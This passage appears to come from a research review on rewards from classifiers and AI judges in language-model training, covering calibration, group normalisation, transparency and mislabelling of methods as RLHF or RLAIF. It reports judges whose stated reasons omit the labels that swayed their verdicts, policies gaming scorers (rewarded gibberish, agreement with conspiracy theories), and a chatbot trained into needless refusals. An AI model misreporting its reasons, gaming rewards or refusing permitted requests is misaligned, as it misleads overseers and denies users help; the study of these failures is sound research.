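Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections carry over from one task to another. Thirteen judges, most of them small, gave the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and code. In the main experiment, the uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on one task made the probabilities worse on another in 34 per cent of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task made them worse in 9 per cent. Afrin and Shihab also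 prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples. A developer who wants calibrated rewards therefore has to keep labelling some of the policy's latest outputs.

These corrections do little, however, when the reward is made of log-odds. Dividing every log-odds score by T has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying β by T, and adding a constant has no effect. In the two-answer example, a T of 2 with β at 1 reduces the rare answer's share from 53 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the right share is 1 per cent. Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues found very effective for classifying prompts, has no effect on the ideal policy either. It measures a guard model's bias on an input with no content and removes it from every score, which only adds a constant to the log-odds.

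To fix the example, a correction has to treat the two answers differently, for instance by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Liu, Shi and Sun write this reward as r(x,y) − λs(x,y), where s measures how uncertain the score is and λ sets the size of the penalty. The rare answer's log-odds exceed the common one's by 4.7, so its penalty would have to be 4.7 larger to cancel the difference. This works only if the scorer's uncertainty estimate shows that the rare answer's score of 0.999 is doubtful.

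Radharapu and colleagues looked for such a signal inside the judge. They trained a linear probe to predict from the judge's activations whether its verdict was right, with the Brier score as the loss. The table gives ECEs with Llama 70B as the judge. They trained the probe on other examples from the first two datasets and on none from the last two.

| Dataset | Confidence stated in words (%) | Agreement among ten verdicts (%) | Probe (%) |
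|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, objective questions | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
| PPE, human preferences | 12.1 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The probe did best on every dataset except RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easy for these judges, so a judge that always reports high confidence is usually right, while the probe's confidence scores are too low. The probe also uses about a tenth of the compute needed to collect ten verdicts.

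Further training can also improve a classifier's calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording reduced their ECE by 35 to 40 per cent on a test of harmful responses. This robustness could matter when a classifier's score is used as a reward, because a policy can easily learn whatever wording happens to score well.

### Rewards normalised within a group

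Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and the algorithm replaces each answer's reward rᵢ with

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

Subtracting the mean cancels any error that shifts every answer's score by the same amount. If a classifier marks down every reply to a question equally because the question contains a slur, the penalty doesn't affect the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any scaling that multiplies all the scores by the same positive factor, so temperature scaling of log-odds has no effect on Aᵢ.

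The division also magnifies small differences. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.91. The eighth gets a normalised reward of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, just as they would if the scores were 1 and 0. If the gap of 0.01 is only a calibration error, the policy still learns from it as strongly as it would from a gap of 1. Even when the scorer is well calibrated, the algorithm discards the information that the eight answers are about equally good. Some versions of the algorithm omit the division for reasons like these, but then larger errors in the gap have larger effects on the policy.

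In the two-answer example, about 8 per cent of groups of eight would contain the rare answer at the start of training. When it appears once, its normalised reward is 2.65 whether the classifier scored it 0.999 or 0.901, and whether the reward is the probability or the log-odds. Because of normalisation, the size of the inflated score makes no difference in such a group, but training still favours the rare answer without good reason.

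Normalisation also removes the part of a judge's score that is often the most accurate. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement reflected which prompts tend to get good answers, and subtracting the group's mean removes that information. Landesberg studied choosing the best of several answers, not training, but a group-normalised reward also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. A developer who plans to use such a reward should therefore test the judge on several answers to each prompt and count how often it gives them all the same score, since the policy learns nothing from those groups.

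## Transparency: what outsiders can inspect

Developers can run tests like these on their own scorers, but outsiders usually have to rely on what the developers publish. An outsider might want to see four things:

- the criterion, or what the scorer is supposed to reward
- the data from which the scorer learned to apply it
- the reason for a particular score
- whether the same answer gets the same score again

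A scorer can be open in one of these ways and closed in the others. Constitutional AI, for example, publishes its 16 principles, but only Anthropic can run the judge that applied them.

### The case for written principles

Bai and colleagues argue that it is hard to see what RLHF trains a model to do. The method uses tens of thousands of human labels, which often remain private. Even when the labels are published, nobody can take in so many and summarise their combined effect, whereas a list of 16 principles takes a few minutes to read.

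The same argument applies to a classifier reward. Its developers can publish a definition of what it detects, but the labels may record something else. Under Perspective's public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that the labelling scheme accepted either condition alone. A rude remark that is unlikely to make anyone leave is therefore toxic under the scheme but not under the definition.

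Two later papers weaken the claim that nobody can summarise so many labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses human comparisons into principles, and *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) converts each choice into a set of common preferences. However, both methods need access to the labels, and they only infer what the labellers wanted, whereas a constitution contains the instructions the judge received.

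### From the written rule to the verdict

An outsider can read a principle without learning how the judge applies it. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests how judges apply rubrics by reversing the numbers on the scale. If 5 meant "excellent" and 1 meant "poor", 1 now means "excellent" and 5 means "poor", and the researchers convert the scores back afterwards. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same verdicts, apart from random variation between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was fully immune to the change. Larger judges weren't reliably less affected, since a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters was more affected than one with 27 billion on four of five benchmarks.

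Judges also differ in strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. More detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy seldom changed much, and the paper concludes that judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But someone who has only the written criteria can't tell how strictly a particular judge applies them.

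Researchers can use a judge's verdicts to infer the rules it seems to follow. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) does this for judges that detect harmful text. The extracted rules closely matched the judges' behaviour, but people in a user study struggled to understand them, and their grasp of the judge's policy improved only marginally. This suggests that an accurate summary of a judge can be almost as hard to use as its labels.

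In Constitutional AI, nobody can trace the distilled preference model's score to a particular principle. An outsider can learn about as much about this model from the constitution as they could about a toxicity classifier from its published labelling instructions.

Researchers can look inside such a model if they have its weights. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activations into features, one of which responds to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. There are too many features for people to interpret by hand, so another model, GPT-4o, wrote the descriptions, and readers have to trust its account of what each feature means.

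### The data behind the score

Outsiders can often find a classifier's biases just by querying it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists toxicity scores that Perspective gave in August 2017. "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a woman" 0.42 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87.

Explaining the scores required the training data. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, found that most of the training comments mentioning these groups were toxic, so the classifier had been trained on too few harmless ones. Jigsaw gave the harmless examples more weight. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried the service again in 2020, these sentences scored better, but they found similar mistakes elsewhere. Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the data or how, so, according to Hartmann and colleagues, outsiders can measure the remaining disparities but can't explain them.

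Outsiders need to see the data as well as the instructions given to annotators. Mu and colleagues gave their annotators detailed guidelines, yet the first preference model trained on those ratings scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Only a third of the acceptable requests came with a low-rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones. This safety data made up 1 per cent of the preference model's training set. OpenAI noticed the fault only after training the over-cautious chatbot described earlier. Someone could have found it by counting the labels, but not by reading the guidelines.

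The relevant data for a judge model includes all the text from which it learned what words such as "harmful" mean, plus the data from any later training. Bai and colleagues object that there are too many human labels to summarise, and this objection applies even more strongly to the judge's training text. A short constitution is readable partly because it leaves so much to the judge's training.

### Do judges give their real reasons?

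A classifier gives no reason for its score, and neither does a judge that answers with a single token, as in the version of Constitutional AI without step-by-step reasoning.

At an earlier stage, Bai and colleagues' models wrote critiques of their own answers and then rewrote the answers. The researchers read samples and found the critiques sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite with no critique worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a critique that is often wrong and makes little difference to the rewrite is weak evidence of why the model changed its answer.

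*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges' stated reasons match what decided their verdicts. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, choosing one text from each pair and giving a brief reason. The researchers added an invented label to each text, for instance dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again.

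The table shows the results for creative writing. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when that text had the favoured label than when the second text did.

| Judge | Shift towards "new" | Reasons that mention the date (%) | Shift towards "educated" author | Reasons that mention education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
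| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

If swapping the labels changes a verdict, the labels must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. If a judge's stated reasons were accurate, they would mention the labels at least half as often as its verdicts shifted. Across all label types, the average shift for creative writing was 23 points, but only 2 per cent of the stated reasons mentioned a label.

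For factual explanations, the labels shifted verdicts by 18 points, and the models mentioned them in 10 per cent of their reasons. These figures look more acceptable than they are, because most of the mentions came from Gemma and Qwen, and some overstated a label's influence. Qwen mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46 per cent of its reasons, although this label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, even though the date shifted its verdicts by 30 points.

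These judges are now old, and because the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, the reason could only justify a verdict already given. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined whether this order matters. Its judges compared summaries by language models with summaries by older programs, using a set of 1,000. They saw either no labels, labels giving each summary's true source, swapped labels, a meaningless badge, or the swapped labels followed by the true ones.

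Labels changed both the verdicts and the explanations. Tapwal and colleagues markedly reduced this effect by having the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Reasons written before the verdict can therefore be more reliable, though the notes can still be biased.

Asking a second judge to check the reasons doesn't help much unless the question is specific. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated models' explanations for denying a request. The judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. These ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. One judge reached 0.97 when asked whether changing the facts in the explanation would get the request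 approved.

Developers can also train judges to give better reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match people's. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, teach a judge to prefer sound justifications among those that reach the same correct verdict. Their method also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, and the share of cases it judged correctly in both orders rose by as much as 14.8 points. But a judge can learn to write human-like reasons without using them to reach its verdict. *Autorubric* requires a reason for every verdict, yet describes such reasons as post-hoc rationalisations that can't replace human review.

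### Reading the weights of a rule-based reward

OpenAI's rule-based reward offers an exact explanation of a different kind. It is a weighted sum, so the difference in reward between answers a and b to the same prompt is

R(a) − R(b) = [R_helpful(a) − R_helpful(b)] + Σ wᵢ[φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b)]

Anyone who has the weights and the feature values can calculate how much each proposition contributed, but they can't break down a preference model's single score this way.

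Mu and colleagues don't publish their fitted weights, but they give a simpler, hand-chosen set. The weights are 1 for the probability that a response is ideal, 1/3 for the probability that it is acceptable with flaws in style, −1/3 for the probability that it is unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for the probability that it contains disallowed content. These weights can put an ideal refusal at most 2/3 ahead of one with flawed style. If the helpfulness model scores the flawed refusal higher by more than that, the flawed refusal gets the higher total reward. Multiplying every weight by 10 raises the maximum lead to about 6.7.

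Outsiders can thus see from the weights, before any training, that the smaller set may not teach good style. In tests on a medium-sized chatbot, only 2.9 per cent of refusals had the ideal style with the smaller weights, compared with 67.5 per cent with the larger ones and 76.7 per cent with fitted weights. However, the chatbot answered fewer acceptable requests with the larger weights, 87.7 per cent instead of 90.3. With fitted weights it answered 93.7 per cent.

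Individual weights are harder to interpret when features overlap. The program calculates the probability that a refusal is ideal partly from the probability that it contains an apology, which is also a separate feature. Fitting can split the effect of apologies between the two features' weights in many ways, so a small weight on apologies doesn't mean they have little effect on the reward.

The features are also only as accurate as the grader. OpenAI's largest grader was right 99.6 per cent of the time about threatening language but only 82.9 per cent about whether a response fully complied. A medium-sized grader was right only 10.1 per cent of the time about whether a response added anything beyond a brief refusal. A penalty for added content would look sensible to someone inspecting it, but with that grader it could lower the reward of refusals that added nothing. The helpfulness score,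 which is also part of the total reward, is as opaque as any other preference model's.

### Scoring the same answer again

Anyone who keeps a copy of a small classifier with downloadable weights can score a text years later and get the same number, apart from tiny rounding differences. They can change one word at a time and measure exactly how the reward would have changed. If the developers also publish the labels and the labelling instructions, outsiders can trace an odd score to its likely cause.

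A judge behind a company's interface may give different verdicts on identical inputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls random sampling, at zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5 and 10 per cent. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, so results may differ on other services. Likely causes include rounding errors that depend on which other requests the servers process at the same time.

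Random flips probably do limited harm in training because they partly average out over thousands of answers. Gemini's list of the best models was the same in all ten runs. But the flips prevent an outsider from confirming that a particular answer received a particular reward.

Replacing the judge causes larger problems. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can change while the answers stay the same. Outsiders can't always avoid a replacement. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but the platform withdrew the older model during the study.

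A narrow classifier such as Perspective can be just as far outside its users' control. Since 2017, researchers have used it to filter training data and to measure the toxicity of language models. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

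Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat Welbl and colleagues' detoxification experiments with the original scorer. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Researchers can use the saved scores to help check old results, but not to score a new model's output.

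The alternatives also have faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both proper version control and a clear statement of what it measures. An open classifier with fixed weights and published labelling instructions would be ideal, but is therefore hard to find.

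Judges can have open weights too. A developer can download gpt-oss-safeguard and keep it unchanged, just like a toxicity classifier. But the judge's prompt is part of the scorer, so a saved copy of the judge can't reproduce its old scores without the exact prompt. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

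## How one label for both misleads claims about alignment methods

Anyone who wants to inspect a scorer must first know what kind it is, and the name of the training method can be misleading. For example, an online course on language models has a lab on RLHF in which students train a model to write less toxic summaries of conversations. The reward is the "not hate" logit of a hate-speech classifier from Facebook. Nobody compares summaries at any stage, so the lab has no human feedback in the usual sense.

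### Papers that use the wrong label

A few research papers use "RLHF" in the same way. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to filter out harmful training data, and its abstract reports that the method works on tasks from standard control problems to "RLHF for large language models". The language-model experiment follows Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial and uses a hate-speech classifier's logit as the reward. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses the same classifier in what it calls "PPO-based RLHF". *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, but describes the experiment more cautiously as "RLHF-style".

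Four people worked on both *A Snapshot of Influence* and *RL-IF*, and *Dr. Post-Training* largely copies the earlier set-up. All three papers probably took the label from the tutorial, since it belongs to a library that many people use for RLHF. In a 2023 Interconnects post, Lambert had already suggested "computational feedback" as a better name for the tutorial's method.

Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest case with the other label, RLAIF, in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*. They trained a model to write counterspeech (replies that rebut hateful comments). The reward combines the scores of three classifiers, for stance, argument quality and toxicity. The paper also attributes some of GPT-3.5's strength to "RLAIF fine-tuning", although Lee and colleagues name RLHF as a key reason for ChatGPT's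 success.

Other researchers used similar scorers without either label. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) trains on a hate-speech classifier and calls this reinforcement learning. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) subtracts Perspective's toxicity score from 1 and calls this a "reward signal". Clear cases of mislabelling are therefore few. A subtler and easier mistake is applying a finding about one kind of reward to the other because both are called AI feedback.

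### "RLAIF matches RLHF, so this classifier reward does too"

The premises of this argument are that RLAIF works as well as RLHF and that training on a classifier's scores is RLAIF. The best-known evidence for the first premise is an experiment by Lee and colleagues. For each of three tasks, they trained one preference model on a judge's choices and another on people's choices, then used each model to train a policy. The judge was the largest version of PaLM 2, while the policies and preference models were the smallest version. The table shows how often people preferred one policy's outputs to another's.

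| Task | RLAIF over starting model (%) | RLHF over starting model (%) | RLAIF over RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 71 | 73 | 50 |
| Helpful dialogue | 63 | 64 | 52 |

In the first two tasks, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. Both methods made outputs longer, which can sway raters, but both still beat the starting model after a correction for length. In the third task, people rated individual replies in potentially harmful conversations. They judged 88 per cent of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for the starting model. RLAIF's lead is statistically significant, though a needless refusal would also count as harmless.

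The argument fails because its premises use "RLAIF" in different senses. In the experiment, the term means that a large general model compared pairs of answers and a preference model learned from its choices. A toxicity classifier does not compare answers, and it can't measure whether a summary is accurate. Supporting the conclusion would require comparing the classifier reward with human feedback on the same task. Ziegler and colleagues did this for cheerful stories, and raters clearly preferred the policy trained on human judgements.

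Hengle and colleagues cite the finding that RLAIF is comparable to older methods just before they introduce their classifiers, but they don't explicitly draw the faulty conclusion. In their own evaluation, a panel of 35 people found 81 per cent of the time that the trained policy's arguments were more effective than those of the same model without reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the classifier rewards helped, but it doesn't show that they match human feedback, because no policy in the comparison was trained on human preferences for counterspeech.

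### Does the gain come from a stronger critic?

The benefit of RLAIF is disputed even when the scorer is a judge model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common recipe for open models, in which developers first fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on comparisons made by GPT-4. GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5, so the second stage might help simply because it was the model's first chance to learn from GPT-4.

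To test this, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on the same prompts in different ways. The usual recipe used GPT-3.5's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts and GPT-4's comparisons of responses to the rest. The alternative trained the model to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older model.

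For almost every base model, adding AI feedback after imitation of GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But imitation of GPT-4 alone did as well as those two stages combined, or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The evaluation should have favoured the models trained on feedback, since the critic and the evaluator were the same model with the same prompt.

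A simulation suggests why. It ranks 100 possible answers by quality, with the teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the untrained policy's on the 40th. The critic can only compare answers the policy writes, and hardly any of these are as good as the teacher's. Training on the comparisons improves the policy, but imitating the teacher improves it more. Feedback could improve the policy more than imitation does if the policy sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's.

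The quality of the base model also mattered. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on comparisons of Llama 7B's answers, it had a win rate of 68.5 per cent, close to the 71.1 per cent it reached when trained on comparisons of its own answers. Llama 7B stayed below 48 per cent with either set of comparisons.

This criticism doesn't affect the finding that RLAIF and RLHF tied, because both policies started from the same model. It casts some doubt on the gain over that model, though. In the summarization task, the starting model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' 79 per cent of the time. Training the model to imitate the large judge's own summaries might have worked just as well. But the gain from direct RLAIF in helpful dialogue can't be due to a stronger critic, because the judge was a copy of the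 starting policy.

Later papers also report useful feedback from weaker judges. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter chatbot answers each prompt itself, uses its answer as a reference to criticise two others, and chooses between them. Policies trained on its choices improved significantly on benchmarks. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak language model on some labelled comparisons and has it label many more. It argues that the most capable models don't necessarily give much better feedback. The most direct reply to Sharma and colleagues would be to show that such feedback works better than imitating the judge's own answers.

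Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to RLHF. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, whereas a language model may need less computing power to write an answer than to read and compare two. The conclusion doesn't extend to classifier rewards either, because a toxicity classifier can't write an answer for the policy to imitate. A developer who has only a classifier therefore can't replace the feedback stage with imitation.

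### "No human labels were used"

A method can depend on human labels even when an AI supplies the reward, though people sometimes assume otherwise. In Hengle and colleagues' method, the argument-quality model was trained on ratings of about 27,000 arguments, the stance classifier on 400,000 labelled examples, including arguments collected by crowdsourcing, and the toxicity classifier on data from a Jigsaw competition. Their paper describes earlier work on RLAIF as succeeding "without relying on human annotators", so a reader could easily assume the same of their own method.

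*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) is more explicit about a similar scorer. It uses Perspective as the reward in a detoxification experiment and explains that Perspective learned from millions of examples that human annotators had labelled for toxicity, none of which came from the policy. This paper groups a classifier's score under human feedback, while Hengle and colleagues' paper groups one under AI feedback.

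Rewards from an AI judge can also depend on human labels. Constitutional AI, for example, still used human comparisons for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues trained their RLAIF preference models only on the judge's choices, but they selected the prompt for each task by checking the judge's choices against human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples.

The mistake is to treat a fact about the last stage of training as a fact about the whole method. "No person compared answers for harmlessness" is accurate for Constitutional AI, and a developer who downloads a classifier could accurately say "we collected no new labels for the reward." The difference matters when the developer wants to reward something new, such as sound medical advice, and the downloaded classifier's labels no longer help.

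### "Oversight improves as models improve"

This claim rests on the hope that more capable models will also be better at supervising other models. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this in tests on summaries, where larger judges agreed with people more often. They also trained two policies that differed only in how well the judge's labels agreed with people's. The policy trained on the labels with higher agreement won significantly more often, though they caution that two policies aren't enough for a firm conclusion.

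A frozen classifier doesn't benefit from this progress. *Dr. Post-Training*, a paper from 2026, takes its reward from a hate-speech classifier published in 2021. Language models have improved a lot since then, but this classifier still makes the same mistakes. The claim holds only if someone replaces the scorer with one that applies the criterion better. Developers can do this for a classifier, or for Constitutional AI's preference model, by retraining it on a stronger judge's labels.

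The claim also needs qualifying for judges. Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, while people agree with each other an estimated 73 to 77 per cent of the time on the same kind of data. This comparison favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs of summaries where the human raters had been confident. Agreement with people also can't show that a judge has become better than people, because the judge's score goes down when it correctly disagrees with a human rater.

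Progress also improves the policies that judges supervise. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, feedback helped most when the critic was stronger than the teacher, which suggests that the judge's relative strength may matter more than its absolute ability. A developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger judge to use. The gain from using a judge identical to the starting policy is encouraging, but it comes from one task with a very small model.

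### "AI feedback is easily gamed" and "AI feedback is robust"

One can find good evidence for either claim by choosing the right experiment. A sentiment classifier rewarded gibberish, for instance, while a small specialised verifier rejected almost every worthless answer. These results concern different scorers on different tasks, so neither supports a claim about AI feedback in general.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* shows how the two kinds of evaluator can be conflated. It lists toxicity classifiers among the evaluators in RLAIF, then warns that a policy may learn to endorse a user's conspiracy theory because the evaluator scores agreement highly.

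A toxicity classifier might also give that answer a high score, but for a different reason: it doesn't check whether the answer is true. The remedies therefore differ. A developer could tell a judge to penalise agreement with false claims and then test whether its verdicts change, but the classifier would need a second scorer that checks facts. Similarly, removing fake instructions from answers protects a judge that might obey them but does little for a classifier that doesn't follow instructions.

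A useful claim about robustness specifies the scorer, the task and the kinds of attack, as in "this verifier accepted 0.4 per cent of 13 types of worthless answer to maths problems". It should also specify whether a policy was trained against the scorer, since a fixed list of tricks can miss those a policy would find during training.

### Is the broad label harmless?

Defenders of broad terms can point out that researchers usually describe their reward in the methods section or an appendix, so a careful reader can find out what the reward was. This is true of the papers discussed here. Hengle and colleagues describe all three classifiers, and *Dr. Post-Training* names its reward model and explains where the set-up came from.

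The choice of scorer also hardly matters for the work of Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Both groups study which training examples help or harm a policy, and their calculations work the same way whoever labelled the scorer's data. They lose little by testing these calculations with a classifier, which doesn't take much compute and gives repeatable scores.

The label affects how far readers think the results extend. A reader who sees "RLHF" in an abstract may conclude that the method works with a preference model trained on people's choices about open-ended answers. Such a model is usually noisier and covers more qualities than a hate-speech classifier. The experiment only shows that the method works when a fixed classifier scores short continuations for toxicity. Describing the classifier in the appendix doesn't help people who read only the abstract or a survey that repeats it.

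The documented harm is small so far, because few papers are mislabelled and none states the worst of the four inferences outright. But the label is easy to correct. "Reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier" is hardly longer than "RLHF-style toxicity mitigation", and it identifies the source of the reward.

### What to report

A description of a reward should include at least who labelled the data, what criterion they applied, which scorer the policy trained on, whether that scorer was frozen, and how the policy was evaluated independently of the scorer.

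The evaluator also has to suit the claim. *HRLAIF* (2024) studies training with AI feedback and measures harmlessness with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier on 6,500 toxic prompts. After 360 steps, the share of responses classed as toxic fell from 1.84 to 0.61 per cent (from about 120 responses to 40). But friendly advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi would probably pass this test, so the result supports a claim about toxicity better than one about harmlessness. *Dr. Post-Training* sensibly evaluates toxicity with a different classifier from the one it uses as a reward. However, the evaluator's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests it was built for Danish, and the prompts are in English.

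The table applies the list to Hengle and colleagues' paper on counterspeech.

| What to state | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Existing datasets of argument ratings, stance labels and toxicity labels, with few details about the labellers |
| Criterion | The reply should oppose the hateful comment, argue well and avoid toxic language |
| Scorer | Two models based on BERT and a RoBERTa classifier from the Detoxify library, with their scores averaged |
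| Frozen or updated | Pretrained classifiers, with no step that updates them during reinforcement learning |
| Independent evaluation | People compared the replies on five qualities, but toxicity was not one of them |

The paper does fairly well on the first four items, although its formula doesn't quite match its text. The text describes an average of the three scores, but the printed formula divides only the stance score by three. If the researchers used the formula as printed, stance counted for much less than the other two qualities.

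The main gap is in the evaluation of toxicity. Hengle and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reduced the average toxicity score from 0.101 to 0.067, but they measured it with Detoxify, the same library that supplied the toxicity reward. A footnote there links to Perspective instead, which leaves some doubt about which scorer they used. If it was Detoxify, the drop shows that the policy learned to score well on its reward, and human ratings would be needed to show that the replies became less toxic.
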